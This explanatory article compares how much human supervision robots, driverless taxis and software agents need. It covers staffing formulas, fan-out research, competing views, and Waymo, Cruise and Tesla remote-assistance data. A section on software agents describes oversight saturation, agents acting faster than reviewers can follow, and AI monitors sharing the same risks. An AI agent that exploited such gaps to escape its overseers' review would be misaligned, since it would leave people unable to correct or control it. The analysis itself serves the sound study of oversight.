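# How much human supervision robots need at work, compared with software agents

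## Robots, software agents and the ways people supervise them

Human supervision of automation is the work people do to keep a machine or program working correctly while it does most of a task by itself. People watch, answer questions, approve steps, take over the controls, or go and free a machine that has stopped. Industrial robots, driverless vehicles and warehouse machines have all needed some supervision, as do the AI programs that now write code and answer office correspondence. The amount of supervision matters for cost, because a robot that needs a full-time attendant saves little labour. It also matters for safety, because a supervisor can prevent an accident only by noticing the danger and acting in time.

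*Embodied AI* means an AI system that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine such as a vehicle, a robot arm or a humanoid. One example is a hospital robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. A *software agent* carries out tasks only through software, by writing code, sending messages or calling other programs. For example, a coding agent given a bug report finds the fault, edits the program and runs the tests.

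Many robots and software agents now run on a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. An insurer might use one language model to sort claims, draft letters and summarise medical reports. A *vision-language-action model* is a foundation model that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. A worker at a packing station can tell an arm that uses one to put the returned shoes in the blue bin, without anyone having to program that motion. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such machines with earlier robots, which engineers built for one narrow job.

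How much a system can do and how closely people supervise it are separate matters. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a software agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. A very capable agent or robotic forklift has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can run unattended all night.

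### Forms of supervision

Continuous watching takes the most time. The clearest case is the safety driver in a test car. *Express Terms* (2026), issued by the California Department of Motor Vehicles, requires this person to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the road, the vehicle and the automated driving system, and be able to take over immediately.

When a system needs approval before an action, it proposes a step, such as sending a payment or deleting a database table, and waits until a person accepts it. That person is the approver, one of five roles that Feng and colleagues list for the user of a software agent (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer). Somebody has to decide which actions need approval, and users of coding agents can often change that setting themselves.

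Remote assistance begins when a machine signals for help. If a driverless car cannot classify an odd arrangement of traffic cones, for example, a person elsewhere looks at the camera images and gives advice, while the car keeps control of its own movement. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes from remote assistance the driving itself, the fallback when something fails, and any immediate safety-critical intervention. Under this definition, a remote assistant does not brake for a pedestrian, though a remote driver could, since remote driving means steering, braking and accelerating from elsewhere in real time. Roboticists usually call this teleoperation when the machine is an arm or a humanoid. Among software agents, the consultant role resembles remote assistance, since the user gives feedback and direction and may have no means of taking the controls.

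Sometimes advice does not get a machine moving again, and people have to travel to it to free, repair or move it. This is called field response. A driverless vehicle that cannot continue should enter a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and someone may then have to retrieve it. California now requires companies to report every "vehicle immobilization", which *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (California State Assembly, 2026) describes as a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone must retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Software agents have no real equivalent, because nobody has to travel to a stalled program.

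The lightest form of supervision is to review work after it is done. For example, a team leader reads a sample of the day's code changes or goes through the log of parcels that a robot dropped. This suits work where mistakes can still be undone.

Most workplaces combine several of these forms of supervision, so a ratio such as "one person per 40 machines" means little unless the form is named. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a similar ratio, with about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for 3,000 driverless taxis. Those agents answer requests and do not continuously monitor the cars, and the count excludes crews who go out to stranded ones. Other ratios describe different kinds of supervision. *GURU* (2026) recounts that US civil drone rules forbid one person to fly more than one small aircraft at a time without a waiver. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous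 Robots?* (2023) reports that one commander directed a swarm of 100 robots of mixed types in field exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The commander completed the missions, but estimates of the commander's workload frequently crossed the threshold for overload, so whether the supervision was successful depends on what an overloaded commander would have missed.

### Three measures and a staffing formula

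The *supervision ratio* is the number of machines or agents per supervisor on duty, not per supervisor employed. Keeping one supervisor on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which requires more than four people on 40-hour contracts.

The *intervention rate* is how often a person has to help or correct a machine, per hour, mile or task. It is easy to misread. California used to require test fleets to report every disengagement, meaning every time the autonomous mode turned off. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department dropped the requirement because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". They counted precautionary and routine takeovers together with real failures, so a car that drove well could have a high count because its test driver was cautious.

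*Human minutes per machine-hour* reflects both how often people help and how long they help each time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports the timings needed to calculate it for a robot learning four handling tasks. On the task that needed the least help, the robot ran for 2,472 seconds and took up 21 seconds of a person's time, or about half a minute per machine-hour. On the task that needed the most, it ran for 1,365 seconds and took up 42 seconds, or about 1.8 minutes per machine-hour.

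From here it is a short step to the number of machines one person can cover. Let λ be the number of requests a machine makes per hour of running, and τ the time a person spends on each request, in hours. One machine then uses up λτ hours of human work in every hour it runs, and N machines use up Nλτ. A supervisor has one hour per hour to give, and can safely be busy for only a share u of it. Setting Nλτ equal to u gives

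N = u / (λτ)

Suppose each machine makes two requests an hour and each takes a minute. λτ is 2 × 1/60, or 1/30, which is two human minutes per machine-hour. If a person can safely be busy half the time, u is 0.5 and N is 15 machines per person. Halving the number of requests doubles N to 30. If each machine still makes two requests an hour but each takes five minutes, N falls to 3. A fleet with rare but difficult problems can therefore need as many people as one with frequent trivial ones.

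The formula also covers approval before an action, though λ then depends on the approval settings as much as on the agent's ability. An agent that stops for approval 30 times an hour, at 20 seconds each time, takes up ten minutes of a person's time per hour. With u at 0.5, one person can supervise three such agents.

At the other extreme, very small values of λ allow very large fleets. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports an estimate by the transport researcher Goodall of how many remote operators would be needed if every car in the United States drove itself. If each car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all the country's driving. But the 397 hours came from Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate in California, a kind of figure the state no longer collects, and disengagements in test cars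 are a poor proxy for requests to a remote centre.

With continuous watching, a person attends to the machine the whole time it runs, so λτ equals 1 and N equals u, which cannot exceed 1. One person can therefore cover at most one machine, and if watchers need breaks, each machine needs more than one person.

In a simulator study described in Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), experienced drivers watched between three and nine self-driving cars and decided when a standby driver should step in. They did best with about five cars, held steady up to seven and got considerably worse at nine. Their average response took 13 seconds, in which a car at 30 miles an hour covers about 170 metres. They supervised more cars than a safety driver does, but they gave each car less attention and responded more slowly.

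### Fan-out and neglect time

The formula has an older relative. In the early 2000s, researchers on human-robot teams wanted to know how many robots one person could run at once, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called that number *fan-out*. They started from *neglect time*, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time it takes to get the robot going again. The fraction of a person's time that one robot demands is then

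interaction effort / (interaction effort + neglect time)

and fan-out is 1 divided by this fraction. A robot that runs alone for 29 minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 30. It is also the machine in the example above: each cycle lasts half an hour and contains one request, which makes two one-minute requests an hour. So fan-out is 1/(λτ), the same as N with u set to 1. Olsen and Goodrich noted that for a teleoperated robot, or an ordinary car, neglect time is so short that the fraction approaches 1.

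In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a version of the idea on people racing for cash prizes to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available. On average, people kept 1.46 robots active when the robots simply stopped at obstacles, 2.94 when they bounced off them, and 5.11 when they planned a path around them. With the same path-planning robots, the average rose to 9.09 when there were fewer obstacles, and fell to 3.97 when the mazes were as dense as the original ones but the display had a lower resolution. A supervision ratio measured at one site may therefore not hold at another with more cluttered aisles or clumsier software.

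Olsen and Wood also broke interaction time into picking the robot that needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. Picking and recalling take longer as the number of robots grows, so τ rises with N. The formula treats τ as fixed, so it tends to overestimate how many robots one person can supervise.

Setting u below 1 corrects for some of this. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators' performance became significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The 0.5 in the example leaves some margin, but it may not be enough. When Cummings and Mitchell added the time that drones spend waiting for their operator, the predicted number of drones per person dropped by up to 67%. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out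 Revisited*, found that the two most common models both overestimate fan-out. They argue that the robot's ability sets only an upper bound, and that actual fan-out falls further below it the less accurately a person estimates how long the robot can run alone.

### What the formula leaves out

N is based on averages, but requests do not arrive evenly. If the 15 machines in the example send requests independently and at random, and the requests vary randomly in length, the supervisor is busy half the time, so about half the requests have to wait. The average wait over all requests is about a minute. If the supervisor is busy 90% of the time, it rises to about nine minutes. When ten supervisors jointly cover 150 machines and each is still busy half the time, fewer than 4% of requests have to wait. Small sites lack this advantage. In the simulations in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital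 Delivery Robots* (2026), robots in a fleet of two waited an average of 1.9 to 2.8 minutes for staff help, depending on the dispatch rule, and every robot fleet tested made more late deliveries than human porters alone.

How much a wait matters depends on what happens during it. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing software agents, applies the same queueing theory to agents that escalate decisions to a person. If the expected wait is longer than the period in which someone could still undo the action, escalation comes too late, and SARC requires the system to treat an unanswered request as a refusal. Software agents can often use the time. In the model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent can continue with other work after asking a question, and may find the answer itself before anyone replies. A robot arm can usually hold still and wait, although it loses working time, but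 a car stopped in a traffic lane obstructs other vehicles while it waits.

Sharing supervisors helps much less when requests have a common cause. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic signals in San Francisco and left Waymo cars stopped on the roads, according to the California State Assembly's paper. That day would barely change the yearly average of λ, but it is when a remote centre needs its spare staff. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) worked out staffing for requests that arrive in batches, sizing the centre by the probability that demand exceeds its capacity. They still found remote support substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

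Harm that occurs without any request for help is a more serious omission, and extra staff at the remote centre would not fix it. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated driving system shutting down, too little time for a remote assistant to read a message. In other cases there is time, but the machine detects nothing wrong. Olsen and Goodrich saw users who happened to be looking step in when a robot was wandering into a dead end it had not yet detected. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the largest source of delay was the operator not noticing that drones needed attention.

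The formula leaves all of this out, because λ counts only the requests that reach a person. If a robot gets worse at detecting its own mistakes, it sends fewer requests, so its λ falls and its N rises. By the formula, it then needs less supervision than before.

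## Four views of how much supervision robots need

Much of the disagreement over how many supervisors robots need is about whether people can rely on a machine to signal that it is in trouble. There are roughly four views. One is that robots need closer supervision than software, because nobody can undo a physical injury and workplaces keep producing new situations. Companies that run driverless vehicles tend to think that a few remote supervisors are enough, and that each will cover more machines as the software improves. Safety engineers would rather build limits into the machine than depend on a person paying attention. Some writers on AI governance worry more about software agents, which act faster than people can follow. Hardly anyone fully accepts any one of these views, and several people make arguments that support two of them.

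### Closer supervision for robots than for software

If a software agent deletes the wrong files in a test environment, nobody gets hurt, and its developers can run the test again. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, points out that researchers can often study a digital system's unsafe outputs offline, while a robot's failures can damage property, injure or kill. Ethics and the law rule out systematic tests in which a robot might harm someone, and safety results from simulators often don't carry over to real robots. A robot may therefore face its first truly dangerous situation at work, with people nearby. The survey recommends better test methods, but its argument is also a good reason to watch a new robot closely.

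The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, explains in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* why walking humanoids are physically dangerous. He writes that they have stiff bodies and powerful motors, which pump energy into the legs whenever the robot starts to tip. If the robot recovers, its legs get rid of that energy by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, the legs swing freely and fast, and can badly injure anyone they hit. The danger is much greater for larger robots, because doubling every length multiplies mass by eight. A full-size humanoid therefore needs about eight times the energy of a half-size one, and more if it also needs proportionally thicker legs.

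Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He does not ask for more supervisors, who could do little about a fall that lasts about a second. He expects nobody will certify humanoids to work among people until someone develops a much safer way for them to walk.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, is more concerned with new situations. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), he defines an edge case as anything that training did not cover well enough, however ordinary it seems to people. His examples include people dressed in yellow and a standing pedestrian who travels at 20 miles an hour. Context creates more cases, since a stop sign on a post calls for different behaviour from one on the side of a school bus. Training cannot cover every combination, so a person has to make the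 judgement when the machine meets one it has not learned, and Koopman concludes that "remote assistants are here to stay".

Koopman expects the same of embodied AI in general. His *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* lists six jobs that people do around such machines: operating them, supervising them, making decisions on request, responding to incidents, standing by, and maintaining them. He says that all six affect safety and that completely hands-off operation "was never a realistic expectation".

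The companies dispute this for people who only answer a vehicle's questions. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman replies with a thought experiment about a tram whose driver has only an accelerator and a brake. First, the driver moves to a remote centre with a video feed, and "stop" and "go" buttons replace the pedals. Then the tram starts handling most traffic lights by itself and contacts the driver only when its software cannot tell what colour a light is. Next, the driver's answer goes through a machine-learning system that has learned to move off on "go". Finally, the job title changes from driver to assistant. At every stage, pressing "go" at a red light can cause the same crash, and Koopman finds no obvious point at which the person stops being a driver. This is a good argument for training remote assistants well and holding them and their employers responsible,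 but it does not show how many assistants a fleet needs.

Missy Cummings, whose work with Mitchell on drone operators is discussed above, is a former US Navy fighter pilot. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) she said that "there is no such thing as truly self-driving cars", since all of them have remote operators "babysitting them". She also distrusts generative AI in safety-critical work, because a model can give two different answers to the same question. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarises the mistakes she saw in early drone operations and now sees again with driverless taxis. Signals arrive late, controls confuse people, and operators get bored when little happens and overwhelmed in an emergency. Most of her remedies would improve the supervision rather than add to it. For example, she would like Waymo's remote assistants to be based closer to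 the cars than the Philippines.

In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how often people help their self-driving vehicles. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to say. Markey's staff argue that a vehicle with nobody on board needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a backup driver. They also treat the companies' assurance that a car will pull over if it loses contact as an admission that it depends on people. That is only partly fair, because a car that can always pull over safely needs people to finish its trip but not to avoid a crash. The staff's better point is that the companies assume the car can reach the roadside without help. Markey (2026) told the federal road safety regulator that the industry was "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators" and urgently needed federal oversight.

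Unions want a human operator in the vehicle. The Teamsters, a large US transport union, back a Massachusetts bill that would require one in every autonomous vehicle to monitor its performance and intervene if necessary (Revere Journal, *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars*, 2025). In a Teamsters press release (2025), Robert Mele, a union official in Texas, said that driverless trucks "will never match having a human behind the wheel". *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (Williams, 2026) reports that labour groups blocked industry-friendly proposals in at least eight states in 2026.

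The unions also openly want to protect jobs, so the staffing levels they win are weak evidence of how much supervision a machine needs. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a US dockworkers' contract in which employers agreed to add one job per semi-automated crane. In New Jersey, the people in those jobs will maintain the equipment rather than operate it.

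None of these people makes the full claim that robots need closer supervision than software agents. Koopman and Markey want people to be accountable for the machines, the Teamsters want a person on board, and Brooks wants people to keep their distance. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025) contrast robots with "virtual AI" and find existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles insufficient. But they recommend measures including compulsory testing and certification, which would check a robot before it starts work and would not settle how closely people should watch it afterwards.

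### A few remote people, and fewer per machine over time

The companies base their case on remote assistance, in which the vehicle keeps driving while people answer its requests, so nobody has to watch it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the people who advise Aurora's driverless trucks with the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. A truck follows the advice only if its software finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, "the safety of the truck should not be affected", because the truck makes a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

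On this view, the number of people at the remote centre determines how long a stopped truck waits but has little effect on whether anyone gets hurt. A company can therefore staff the centre for ordinary demand, as it would a call centre.

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, told Markey in the company's reply to the same inquiry that software improvements have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile. He expects this to continue, and wrote that "our staffing levels will change accordingly". Each exchange typically lasts only seconds, after which the assistant is free to help another car. In the staffing formula, τ is already small and λ is falling, so N should rise. McNamara can also point to Waymo's safety record. By the company's count, its cars have had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, without anyone continuously watching them.

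A fleet that makes fewer requests per mile may not need fewer employees. If its mileage doubles while requests per mile fall by a third, total requests rise by a third. McNamara predicts a better supervision ratio, but his wording does not rule out growth in the remote centres. Tesla wrote in its own reply to Markey that it would "continue to build robust remote assistance operations" as its service expands.

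Nobody outside Waymo can check the forecast, because the company treats the number of requests as a trade secret. McNamara also argues that the raw count would be misleading, since the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers. That is a reasonable objection to publishing every request, but Waymo could publish only the number that people answered and the time they spent on them, which determine how many people it needs.

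The companies' remote staff also do different work, which makes their headcounts hard to compare. Waymo's assistants do not monitor the cars, while Zoox's staff monitor the fleet and give guidance when a car requests it. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour, to move a badly placed car without waiting for a field crew.

Not all supporters of remote assistance expect the number to approach zero. Kyle Vogt, who ran General Motors' driverless taxi company Cruise, said in 2022 that he could offer his customers "peace of mind" because a human would always be there to help. "I don't know why I'd ever want to get rid of that", he added (Carrier Management, 2022). His position is close to Koopman's, although Vogt presented the remote human as a reassurance and Koopman sees the work as a safety job that needs rules.

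Koopman and the companies disagree more sharply about what happens when the exchange goes wrong. Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would reject dangerous advice. But in January 2026, a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. Koopman also asks what happens if the machine fails to seek help when it should, which the staffing formula leaves out.

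### Limits built into the machine

Many factory robots work inside a cell with a light beam across the entrance and stop when someone walks through the beam. This is a *protective stop*, which a safety sensor or limit triggers without any human decision. *Functional safety* is the engineering discipline of showing that such safety functions work reliably enough, even when parts fail. Standards committees for machinery have long asked designers to remove a hazard if they can, guard against whatever remains, and rely on warnings and training only after that, an order of priority that makes a supervisor with a stop button a fallback.

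The main reason to put people last is that their attention fades. In a driving simulator, Cummings and her colleagues found that people's brain activity dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even though they were doing the driving. Someone who only watches a robot has less to do than a driver. Cummings concludes that cars that rely on a driver to step in need a way to detect whether the driver is paying attention, but a safety engineer could take the same finding as a reason not to rely on the driver at all.

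Koopman agrees with much of this, although he wants to keep people involved. In his sequence for handling an edge case, the machine first detects the problem and makes itself safe, and only then calls for help. Making itself safe might mean pausing, pulling over, circling in mid-flight or cutting power to the motors. Koopman writes that safety must hold "even if comms blackout". Once the machine has prevented the harm, a person gets it working again. Aurora's rule about unanswered requests follows the same principle, so the companies' case for small remote teams depends on built-in safeguards that work.

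Some companies apply built-in limits to remote operators too, in case the operators make mistakes. Tesla's remote operators can begin direct control only when the car is stationary and the system has checked the connection and the vehicle's health. Nuro, which also makes automated driving systems, designs its software to override remote inputs that could create a safety risk.

The simplest way to limit a humanoid robot is to fence it off from workers. In the comments under Brooks's essay, someone who appears to work for Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Digit, wrote that robotics in general accepts physical separation from workers, so humanoids are "nothing special" in the short term. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely leave its cell in an industrial setting. Brooks replied that "all future timelines are conservative until they are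 not".

Stopping is not always safe, though. Brooks noted in the same exchange that a legged robot, unlike a wheeled one, can fall on someone when it loses power. A car stopped in a traffic lane is also a hazard. Engineers can also specify only so much in advance. They can cap a robot's speed and force, but a robot within those limits can still put a heavy box on a shelf that will not hold it.

*From bits to atoms* (2026), another survey of embodied AI safety, adds that faults and attacks can spread between a robot's cloud services, decision software, operating software and physical parts. A force limit in the arm will not correct a false instruction from the cloud, though it may reduce the damage. The survey therefore favours defences at several levels. Safety engineers have a strong argument against relying on a person as the only defence, though their argument for having nobody there is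 weaker.

### More supervision for software agents than for robots

A software agent with access to a company's email could send hundreds of messages before its supervisor has read the first. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats this speed as the central difficulty of human oversight. People are supposed to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary, but agents work at "superhuman speed and scale" and may start further agents. Emergency kill switches and rollbacks, which restore an earlier state, might not help. A kill switch works only if somebody realises in time that it is needed, and a rollback cannot recall a confidential document that outsiders have already read.

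Copying makes the problem larger. Anyone can duplicate a trained AI system as many times as they like, according to a remark quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), and a single platform can interact with billions of people. Every copy shares the original's faults, so all of them may make the same mistake at the same time, leaving their supervisors with many problems at once, as happened to Waymo's in the San Francisco power cut.

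Adding reviewers may not be enough either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more activity than people can properly check. Reviewers start to trust the output and stop forming their own understanding of the task. Repeated approval requests tire them until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills needed to spot errors. All this can happen well before anything visibly fails, while the company's records still show human approvals.

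*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) challenges the idea that software mistakes are easy to catch and reverse. Agents can take wrong actions with irreversible consequences, and people who review only the finished output miss many of the errors. Testing beforehand cannot solve this problem, because agents are built to work flexibly in many settings and nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take. Thorough tests of long tasks also cost too much for most companies. The paper concludes that agents need human supervision while they work. Its reasoning is much like Koopman's about robots, but applied to office systems instead of streets. The fact that robots meet new situations therefore does not by itself show that they need more supervision than software agents.

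These four works are about software, and none of them argues that robots need less supervision than software agents. That part of the view is an inference, though a plausible one. A robot arm can hurt only people within its reach, its motors have a maximum force, and a fence can keep everyone out, but none of these limits applies to a software agent with a password it shouldn't have.

But a fault can affect many robots at once if they share software. Carrier Management reported that General Motors recalled and updated the software in 80 Cruise vehicles after one crash in San Francisco in June 2022. Robots that run copies of one foundation model could share a fault in the same way. Robots can also cause harm quickly, since a falling humanoid gives a bystander very little time to react.

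If agents act faster than people can follow, adding human supervisors will not let companies keep up with them. Companies would have to slow the agents down, restrict what they can reach, or use other AI systems to monitor them, and *Governing AI Agents* warns that the monitoring systems are open to the same risks. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that effective oversight can be costly enough to undermine the reason for using an agent. Much of the argument for supervising software more closely therefore also supports building limits into it.

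### Four questions on which the views part

The best evidence on whether fleets need fewer people per machine as they mature, as the companies forecast, would be human minutes per machine-hour over several years, counting both field crews and remote assistants. A steady fall, including in new cities or warehouses, would support Waymo. Koopman's expectation would look more plausible if the figure levelled off, or if requests for help became rarer but took longer because only the hard ones were left. If requests fell but accidents in which the machine never signalled for help became more common, that would count heavily against the companies.

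The unions and the safety engineers disagree about whether a human supervisor can prevent physical harm. Accident reports can help if they record the time between the first sign of danger and the injury, and what the supervisor was doing. If that time is often several seconds, and attentive people use it to stop the machine, there is a good case for keeping a person on board or nearby. If it is usually under a second, or if supervisors tend to miss the danger, the engineers are right to look for other ways to prevent harm. Injury rates before and after a company removes its safety drivers would test both positions, provided the vehicles kept doing the same kind of work.

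Whether software is easier to supervise depends on how many harmful actions people catch in time and how many they can reverse afterwards. If reviewers stop most of an agent's serious mistakes and can repair the rest from a backup, robots would need closer supervision. If reviewers approve almost everything and discover the damage days later in several systems at once, the governance writers have the better case. The harm may also depend mostly on what a company allows the robot or agent to do. A robot in a fenced cell might need less supervision than an agent that can make payments, while a robot in a hospital ward might need more.

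The last question is whether built-in safeguards still work when a foundation model chooses the action. A conventional factory robot repeats a motion that engineers have checked in advance, whereas a robot with a vision-language-action model may produce a motion that nobody has seen before. A speed limit works the same way on both robots, but the safe speed may differ if the model has the robot pick up a knife. Safety engineers could point to low injury rates where people work alongside such robots with the usual stops and limits in place. The strongest evidence against them would be injuries that happened even though every safety function worked as designed. Those injuries would justify closer human supervision only if a person watching could have seen them coming.

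## How many people driverless vehicles need

Driverless taxis are the best test of the companies' forecast that a fleet needs fewer people per machine as it matures. Several companies have carried passengers for years. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's commercial fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles. But the companies keep most of their year-by-year numbers private, so the nearest substitute is comparing Cruise in 2023 with Waymo in 2026, and that comparison needs some care.

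### Cruise's figures from 2023

In November 2023, The New York Times reported that workers at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise responded by disclosing more about its remote help than most companies have since. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said people were remotely assisting the cars 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban areas. A spokesperson added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise robotaxis require remote human assistance every 4 to 5 miles* (2023). The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles.

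In a comment quoted by Teslarati, Vogt objected that the newspaper's count measured how often a car opened a session, and said that the car resolved many sessions before anyone looked. The spokesperson also said that cars often opened a session before it was certain they would need help. People therefore helped less often than every four to five miles, but how much less often is unknown.

The figures are at least consistent with one another. Someone who covers 15 cars and spends 2% of their time on each is busy 30% of the time. With 20 cars at 4% each, they are busy 80% of the time, above the 70% at which drone operators' performance tends to suffer. The figures also imply that a session lasts roughly half a minute. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles an hour, a car takes 18 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, and 3% of that is about 32 seconds.

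Vogt wrote that cars already needed help so rarely that there wasn't "a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further". The savings do shrink quickly. Going from one attendant per car to one assistant per 20 cars saves 95% of the attendant's time, while going from 20 cars to 40 saves only another 2.5% of the original time. *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) found the same pattern in a detailed cost model. Costs are very sensitive to staffing when each worker covers few vehicles, but companies reach economies of scale fairly quickly. A company has a strong financial reason to remove the attendant and a much weaker one to go from 40 cars per assistant to 80, so the ratio could level off even if the software keeps improving.

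### Waymo's 43 cars per agent

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Each week, the fleet drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. Keeping 70 agents on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 11,760 agent-hours, so the fleet drove about 340 miles and gave about 34 rides per agent-hour. If agents work 40 hours a week, Waymo needs about 294 of them on the payroll, or one for every ten cars.

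These numbers show that people aren't secretly driving the cars remotely, since a remote driver can drive only one car at a time and couldn't cover 340 miles in an hour of city traffic. A commentary on the website Human Progress makes a similar point. But the numbers don't show how often the cars request help, because one agent could cover 43 cars that sent requests constantly if each request took only a few seconds to answer. The commentary's further claim, that the cars must be handling the vast majority of situations without requesting human input, therefore doesn't follow.

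If Waymo's cars opened a session every four to five miles, as Cruise's once did, each agent would face 68 to 85 sessions an hour, or one every 42 to 53 seconds. Waymo's Ryan McNamara says exchanges typically last only seconds, so its staff could probably cope even at that rate. Waymo's cars may well send far fewer requests, but that can't be inferred from its ratio of cars to agents.

The difference between Cruise's 15 or 20 cars per agent and Waymo's 43 is also smaller than it looks, because some of Waymo's cars are charging, parked or waiting to be cleaned. Waymo's cars together drive four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If moving cars average 15 miles an hour, roughly 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. If Cruise counted only the cars it had on the road, Waymo's ratio was barely better.

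Two other differences make Waymo and Cruise harder to compare. Waymo's 70 people include a specialist team that deals with collisions, police and towing, so fewer than 70 answer ordinary requests, and each covers more cars than the headline ratio suggests. Waymo's fleet was also larger than Cruise's, and having a larger pool of agents could have let each one cover more cars, even if the cars needed just as much help.

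Miles per agent-hour is also a flawed measure because it counts miles driven without a passenger. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If that held for the whole company in February, only a little over 170 of the 340 miles per agent-hour had a passenger on board. Rides per agent-hour would better measure what the remote staff make possible.

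The February figures are already out of date. Waymo had 4,000 cars by October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its reported target for the end of 2026 is 8,000 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In September it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, nearly matching its companywide weekly total in February. It served 13 metropolitan areas by then but still kept its exact fleet sizes private (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*).

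Dividing October's 4,000 cars by February's 70 agents would give 57 cars per agent, but Waymo may have hired more agents since February. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty and close to 2,000 on the payroll. To cover that fleet with 70 agents on duty, Waymo would have to cut each car's agent time by 85%.

Regulation can also change how many vehicles each remote operator supervises. Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, partly for safety and partly because they worried about taxi drivers' jobs. They have since loosened the rule, so a Chinese company could have assigned more vehicles to each operator without improving its cars.

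### What happens when a car requests help

A Waymo car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Software passes the request to an available human agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question, while the car keeps working on the problem. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023), in *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, interviewed an expert who said that in such an exchange the scene appears almost instantly on the remote assistant's terminal, with views from the car's cameras and an overlay of data from its laser sensors.

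The agent then answers. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is empty or needs cleaning, while others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. The car compares a suggested path with what its sensors currently detect, and may reject it or wait. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits to take the agent's route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

If advice doesn't solve the problem, Waymo's specialist team in the United States takes over the case. The team has a tool that can prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles. McNamara wrote that, as of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

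Tesla's remote staff have more direct control. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, they can advise the car, change its route, reboot its systems or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. Remote driving takes more of an operator's time than giving advice, because the operator can't attend to any other car until that one is out of the way. An operator giving advice can help dozens of cars in an hour.

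Tesla's crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, include three crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025 a Tesla would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board requested support. The remote operator drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026 another operator took over after a monitor asked for help with navigation, and hit a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. The report on the third crash, in Houston, was the first of Tesla's 22 to list the operator as remote (Electrek, 2026).

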